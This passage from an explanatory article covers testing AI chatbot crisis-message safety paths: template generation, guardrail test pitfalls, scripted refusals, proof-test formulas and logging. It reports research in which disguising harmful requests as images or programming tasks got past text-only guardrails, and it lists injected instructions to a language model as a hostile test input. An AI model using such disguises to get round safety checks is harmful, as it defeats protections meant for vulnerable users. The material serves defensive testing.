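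The researchers wrote seven scenarios about patients with suicidal thoughts. Each had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added objective findings such as laboratory results. They sent each of the 14 short case descriptions, or vignettes, 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, what friends or family had said, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The banner appeared for only 4 of the vignettes and never appeared in the 160 attempts with the other ten.

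The clearest comparison involves a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When he described only his symptoms, the banner with a direct link to a crisis line appeared all 16 times. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it never appeared, even though normal results don't make an overdose less likely. In both versions, the chatbot told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable.

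The banner also appeared less often when patients had a method in mind. It appeared in one of the six vignettes about such patients and in three of the other eight. Ramaswamy and colleagues see this as backwards, since patients with a method in mind are at higher risk. With so few vignettes, the difference could be due to chance. The blood test result is harder to dismiss, although it comes from a single patient.

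The study doesn't explain why the test results had this effect. A classifier that scores the whole message might give less weight to one alarming sentence among several reassuring ones, but that is only a guess.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticises the study for making the chatbot choose one of four letters, because language models behave differently when they must pick an option than when they answer freely. This is a serious objection to the study's main finding, that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It matters less for the comparison between the 27-year-old's two messages, because both asked for an answer in the same format. Still, the banner might appear more or less often when people write in their own words. The results also cover three days just after launch, and OpenAI may have changed the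 product since.

A downstream check would not have caught this fault, because the trigger failed and there was no message to check. Users were also poorly placed to notice it. About 40 million people a day were using the tool within weeks of its release, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, but each saw only their own conversation. To discover that blood tests made the difference, someone had to send the same message with and without them.

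### Are rockets and servers a fair comparison?

We may not be able to learn much about chatbots from a rocket. A rocket flies once, while a popular chatbot has millions of conversations, so even code for unusual cases runs fairly often. Language models also fail differently, with errors that come and go from one reply to the next. Because inquiries examine disasters and not the many systems that worked, three famous failures can't show how common latent faults are.

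The last point is right, so nobody should apply Yuan and colleagues' percentages to chatbots. The point about language models is also right for any text that a model writes or rephrases. The Ariane and CrowdStrike software is not a good guide to when a model will leave out a helpline.

But stored safety messages depend on lookup tables, fields and error handling, which are ordinary software and can fail in the ways described above. Even the ChatGPT Health banner appeared either every time or never for the 27-year-old.

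High volume helps expose faults less than it seems to. An insurer a hundred times larger would send its Spanish last-resort message about nine times a month instead of once every 11 months. If the message were faulty, each recipient would see it once and have nothing to compare it with.

The biggest difference between these cases and a chatbot is that the operators knew at once that something was wrong, because the rocket exploded, the computers crashed and millions of phones went off. A wrong helpline number causes no crash, so the fault could last much longer. However, the insurer can trigger its own guardrail whenever it likes, whereas Ariane's engineers could not reproduce a real launch on the ground.

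## How can a safety path be tested?

The insurer wrote its templates and controls the table that fills them, so it can generate nearly every safety message before release. After release, its staff can send requests like those a member in crisis would send and check what arrives. The insurer needs both kinds of test, which should include faults that ordinary use might not trigger for months.

### Generating every message before release

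Suppose the insurer has six templates: self-harm, eating disorders, medical advice, financial advice, legal advice and everything else. Three countries and five languages could make 15 locales, but three of these combinations are so rare that the insurer uses English text with local numbers for them. That leaves 12 distinct locales. Messages go out by web chat, text message or telephone. For each combination, the test tries four kinds of field value:

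| Field value | What the test puts in | What should come out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct values for the locale | The approved text, exactly |
| Missing | Nothing in a required field, such as the helpline number | The last-resort message in the right language, and an alert to staff |
| Overlong | A topic of 300 characters | The approved text with "this request" instead of the topic |
| Hostile | A topic with a link, HTML markup and an instruction to a language model | The approved text with "this request" instead of the topic |

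This gives 6 × 12 × 3 × 4 = 864 outputs. Software can generate them in seconds, so the insurer can repeat the test after every change.

Once people have read and approved the normal messages, software can compare each new output with the approved one and show staff only the differences. If a developer updates the British helpline and an Australian message changes too, the comparison will show staff the mistake before any member sees the message.

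To avoid the gap in CrowdStrike's tests, the normal values should include a nurse on duty. A few night-time messages can then confirm that the line disappears when it should.

The 864 outputs contain only one faulty field at a time. If every template had five fields and the test covered every combination of the four kinds of value, there would be 221,184 outputs. Nobody could read them all, but software could check that each crisis message has the right emergency number and no leftover braces.

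### Running approved messages through later guardrails

To find false alarms before release, the insurer should also send its approved messages through every guardrail that could run after the replacement.

NeMo Guardrails can test a safety path without generating an answer. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an address, `/v1/guardrail/checks`, where an operator can send a batch of messages. For each message, the service reports whether each check passed or blocked it. The test needs no language model if the checks use only built-in detectors, such as text patterns, but a check that uses a model as a judge still has to call that model.

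A careless test can pass without running the output checks. The service chooses checks based on the sender's role and runs output checks only on messages labelled "assistant". If the insurer labelled its crisis message "user", the service would run the input checks instead. Red Hat's example for this address configures only input checks, so an insurer that copied it would have no output checks to test. Each batch should therefore include a few messages that the checks ought to block, because if those get through, the test is broken.

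Red Hat's sample settings also show why the test is worth running. One configuration checks the output for names, email addresses and telephone numbers, so it could flag a helpline's details. Another asks a language model to block any response that doesn't "answer the user's input". A correct refusal doesn't answer the user's question, so a model that applied this rule strictly would block it.

Developers who use the toolkit directly can make a different mistake by testing the wrong message. According to NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference*, they can supply a finished message and request only the output checks. This works as expected on the LLMRails engine, but on IORails, the toolkit's other engine, the same call makes the main model write a new answer, so the test would evaluate that answer instead of the approved message. NVIDIA recommends its `check()` function, which generates nothing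 on either engine.

Amazon Bedrock poses a similar risk. According to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, the test window uses a guardrail's working draft by default, while an application uses the saved version its developers selected. The insurer could fix a false alarm in the draft, see the test pass, and leave the fault in the version its members use.

### Scripting refusals and other failures

A model provider seldom refuses or fails when a test needs it to, so developers replace it with a scripted provider, a small program that returns whatever response the test requires. In an example from one such tool, *llmposter 0.4.6*, the provider refuses a request. The test confirms that the refusal text is in its own field, that the usual content field is empty, and that the response ends with "stop", as an ordinary answer would. Software that read only the content field would show the user a blank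 message.

Joshi gives a more demanding test for refusals. In one case the scripted provider refuses once, in another a content filter blocks the reply five times, and in a third the filter blocks it six times. Crewroom, Joshi's harness, retries up to five times after a filter blocks a reply, so the sixth block tests what the user sees when it gives up. Joshi runs each case with and without a request to use a tool. The test checks the notices on screen, the removal of the blocked text, the final line, the owner of any policy link and what the model receives next.

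The insurer could write similar scripts for its own safety path:

- The provider refuses, or returns an empty reply.
- The helpline directory returns an error, or doesn't respond.
- A downstream check crashes.
- The text message service rejects the message.

In the first three cases, the member should still get a number to call. In the fourth, the software should try another channel. A simulated clock lets the test run through minutes of waiting in a fraction of a second.

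Joshi's results suggest that ordinary scenarios are a poor substitute for scripted failures. The main function in Crewroom can end in 62 ways. One set of 65 recorded scenarios reached only 16 of them, while the scripted failures reached 61. The full set of tests took about four minutes.

But the scripted tests missed the refusal that Crewroom showed as an empty reply. Crewroom supports several provider formats, and most of the scripted failures ran in only one. That refusal appeared on a secondary route. An insurer with a backup provider should therefore run every script in that provider's format too.

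#### Testing the tests

Joshi also checks whether the tests can fail by making small deliberate mistakes in a copy of the program. Swapping the order of two results changed 20 of the recorded outputs, so the tests detected that mistake. If a deliberate mistake doesn't change any recorded output, a test is missing.

The insurer could deliberately change one digit of the British helpline number, delete the search for leftover braces, or rename the file that holds the last-resort message. If the tests still pass after any of these changes, they would also pass if a developer made the same mistake by accident.

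### Sending test requests through the live system

Tests before release can't show that the live system has the right files, settings and accounts. Joshi lists several reasons why Crewroom's tests passed while the installed application was wrong, including a setting that was absent from the tests and a simulated clock that hid a real wait. The insurer should therefore send requests every day from test accounts in all 12 locales. Testing the self-harm template once a day in each locale and channel takes 36 requests.

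A test should follow the safety message all the way to the member's screen. Software can read the message from a real phone and compare it with the approved text, and a person can look at a sample each week for problems such as a phone number that nobody can tap. For the telephone line, a person should listen to the recording. Some of the test phones need local SIM cards, because a test run from an office in Ohio won't show how the software locates a member in Leeds.

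Test requests need a label so that nurses don't ring a test account and the insurer doesn't count the messages as real referrals. The software should use the label only at the end, when it would book a call or update the statistics. If it used the label earlier, for example to skip a slow check, the test would no longer follow the same path as members' messages.

#### What should set off the guardrail?

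A fixed test phrase is convenient because the guardrail always blocks it. In 2025 Anthropic published one for developers to test how their software handles refusals, though the page's November 2026 version doesn't include it. The insurer can add its own phrase, and nobody could do much harm with it because it only produces a crisis message.

A fixed phrase tests everything after the trigger but not whether the guardrail recognises a real crisis. To test that, the insurer needs varied, realistic requests, preferably written with clinicians. Some should come in pairs that differ in one harmless detail. A pair like this revealed that adding normal blood test results switched off the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health.

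The daily tests should also cause some failures on purpose. For example, a Spanish-language test account with an empty helpline field makes the software send the Spanish last-resort message every day. The test can also confirm that the alert reaches a current member of the insurer's staff, not a former employee's inbox.

#### Calling the numbers

Someone has to call each helpline to check that it hasn't closed or changed its number, because comparing the screen with the approved text won't reveal this. Calling each of the insurer's three helplines monthly takes 36 calls a year.

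The insurer should first agree on the schedule for test calls with each helpline, because a call at a busy time could keep someone in crisis waiting. The caller should say at once that the call is a test, then confirm the service's name, opening hours, languages and any menu options the message mentions. The call should come from the country where members will use the number. Staff shouldn't make test calls to 911, 999 or 000, and can confirm those numbers with official sources instead.

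Helplines can also agree to warn the insurer before they change anything. This would catch a planned change earlier than any schedule of calls.

### How often should the tests run?

Chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that may go unused for years, so they too are prone to hidden faults. Engineers look for these faults with proof tests, repeated at fixed intervals. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of a hidden fault grows over time until someone finds and repairs the fault.

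A short formula connects the test interval with the time a system spends broken. Let λ be the number of silent faults a year and τ the time between tests, in years. A fault can appear at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval, τ/2. The share of time the system is broken is then about:

> λ·τ / 2

Suppose one of the insurer's safety paths, such as Spanish text messages in the United States, develops two silent faults a year. With monthly tests each fault lasts about half a month, so the path is broken for about one month a year, or 8.3% of the time. With daily tests it is broken for about one day a year, or 0.27%.

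The formula is an approximation that works only when faults are rare compared with tests. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, also give an exact version, which for a single component is:

> 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

| Time between tests | Approximate share of time broken | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 100% | 57% |
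| Three months | 25% | 21% |
| One month | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| One week | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| One day | 0.27% | 0.27% |

#### What the formula assumes

Both versions assume that the path works at the start and that only tests reveal faults. They also assume that faults appear at a constant rate, that every test finds every fault, and that somebody repairs each fault immediately. The insurer can't rely on these last three assumptions.

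If each of the two faults took two days to repair, the path would be broken for another four days a year, or 1.1% of the time. With daily tests, the path would be broken four times as long during repairs as while waiting for the next test. The insurer can shorten the time broken during repairs by switching the path to the last-resort message as soon as a test fails, as long as the fault hasn't broken that message too.

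Software faults also don't appear at a constant rate. Engineers use these formulas for hardware that fails at random, but a wrong number usually enters the insurer's table when somebody edits it. The insurer should therefore run the tests after every change, and also every day because a provider or a phone company can change something without telling the insurer.

The assumption that tests find every hidden failure has the largest effect. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) separates hidden failures that a proof test can find from those that only a real emergency reveals. It assumes in its worked examples that proof tests can find 90% or 70% of hidden failures.

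Suppose the insurer's daily tests find 90% of the safety path's faults, and a thorough yearly review finds the rest. The faults that daily tests find would leave the path broken about 0.25% of the time. The others appear once every five years but last six months on average, so they would leave it broken about another 10% of the time. Testing every hour would barely change the total, but raising the share of faults that daily tests find from 90% to 95% would nearly halve it. Once the insurer tests every day, it should therefore focus on finding more kinds of fault.

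#### Where the fault rate comes from

The insurer can replace the assumed two faults a year with a rate from its own records. Brissaud and colleagues did this for a fire prevention system that uses oxygen sensors. Tests found 51 failures in 96 sensor-years, or about one failure per sensor every two years. Most of the tests were quick visual and electronic checks every three months, with a full test once a year. By comparing the results, the researchers estimated that a quick check could find 42% of failures.

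The insurer could compare its daily tests with its yearly review in the same way. If the review keeps finding old faults, the daily tests are missing them. A few faults a year would give only a rough estimate, but still a better one than a guess.

### What to record

When a test fails or a member complains, staff need to find the step that went wrong. For each replacement message, the log should contain:

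| Record | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Self-harm classifier, version 14, blocked the request | A guardrail that has stopped firing |
| Template version | Self-harm template, version 7 | A server that still sends last month's text |
| Locale and its source | UK, English; country from the phone's location | A country that the software took from a language setting |
| Check results | Exact match passed; number check passed | A check that crashed or raised a false alarm |
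| Delivery | Text message service accepted the message at 21:04 | A message that never left |

The check results should show whether a check rejected the text or failed to run, as the log on NVIDIA's IORails engine does. A check that keeps failing to run needs repair, while one that keeps rejecting correct messages may need a different rule.

A daily count can show where messages disappear. If the self-harm guardrail fired 33 times and the insurer delivered 31 messages, staff should look for the other two.

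These records are sensitive because they show which members may be suicidal. Red Hat advises operators to turn off message content recording in live systems. AWS's detailed trace includes the words that matched a filter, so it could store part of a member's request. With fixed templates and a closed list of topics, the insurer can reconstruct what it sent from the template version, locale and topic, so it doesn't need to store the conversation.

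Red Hat also suggests that busy services record only a sample of requests. That would be a mistake for replacement messages. If the insurer recorded one request in ten, it would probably miss the only Spanish last-resort message it sent that year.

### Which part of the system refused?

A steady number of refusals doesn't prove that a guardrail works, because the model can also refuse. To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. When WildGuard blocked a request, it sent a fixed refusal and the model never ran. The researchers could count these blocks by searching for that exact text, and use a language model to count the refusals the models wrote.

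When the harmful request was in an image, WildGuard blocked nothing, and every refusal came from the models. When the request was in the text but disguised, for instance as a programming task, WildGuard produced 41–45% of the refusals. Its share rose to 99% when the researchers gave it the original, undisguised request, which a real operator wouldn't have.

Another comparison shows how a model's own refusals can hide a guardrail that does nothing. Given 100 harmful requests in images, one system refused all 100 and another refused 91. The first system's guardrail, which reads images, produced 99 of its refusals, while the second's, which reads only text, produced none. When the researchers used a more compliant model, 60% of the attacks succeeded without a guardrail. Two text-only guardrails left the rate at 59% and 61%, while the one that reads images cut it to 2%.

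The insurer could have the same problem if its self-harm guardrail stopped firing. The model might still refuse to say how much medication is fatal, so the total number of refusals would hardly change. But members would get the model's own reply instead of the approved template, and DistressBench suggests that this reply would sometimes leave out the helpline.

Zhang and colleagues insist on an exact match because a search for similar wording would also count refusals that the model wrote. Exact matching works for a fixed refusal, but the insurer's templates contain fields, and a later filter might alter the text, so a template number in the log is more reliable. The insurer should also record empty replies as faults. The study counted them as refusals, which suits a test of whether harmful answers get through but would hide blank screens from the insurer.

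The insurer also has to distinguish between the kinds of refusal it gets from its model provider. Anthropic lists classifier refusals, which error monitoring misses because they arrive as successful responses, refusals that the model writes, and requests that the service rejects with an error code.

Knowing which part of the system refused doesn't show how much harm each part prevented. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system whose guardrail contributes nothing may still be safe if the model refuses well. But for a crisis message, the insurer needs the guardrail to trigger, because the member gets the approved text only when it does.

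### What tests leave for run-time checks

Even in industry, some tests are impossible. HSE gives the example of canisters that put out explosions, which a full test would destroy. Brissaud and colleagues note that only a test in real conditions can be called complete, and that such a test may create more danger than it prevents. The insurer can't put a member in danger to learn whether its message helps. Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis can judge the wording, but they won't be reading it in the same state of mind as a member in crisis.

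Some facts will also change between tests. If a helpline closed the day after a monthly call, the insurer's messages would be wrong for about four weeks unless the helpline told the insurer. A run-time check wouldn't help, because its list would contain the same closed number, but a directory that tracks changes might.

Run-time checks are more useful for situations that nobody thought to test. The 864 outputs cover only the locales and field values that the insurer listed. A member might write from a country that isn't on the list, or a phone update might change how the software reads her location. The insurer can't predict every cause, but an empty field, an altered sentence or a number for another country looks much the same whatever caused it, so the checks for these faults should run on every message.

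They are also the only way to check anything that depends on when a message is sent, such as whether a nurse is free to call.
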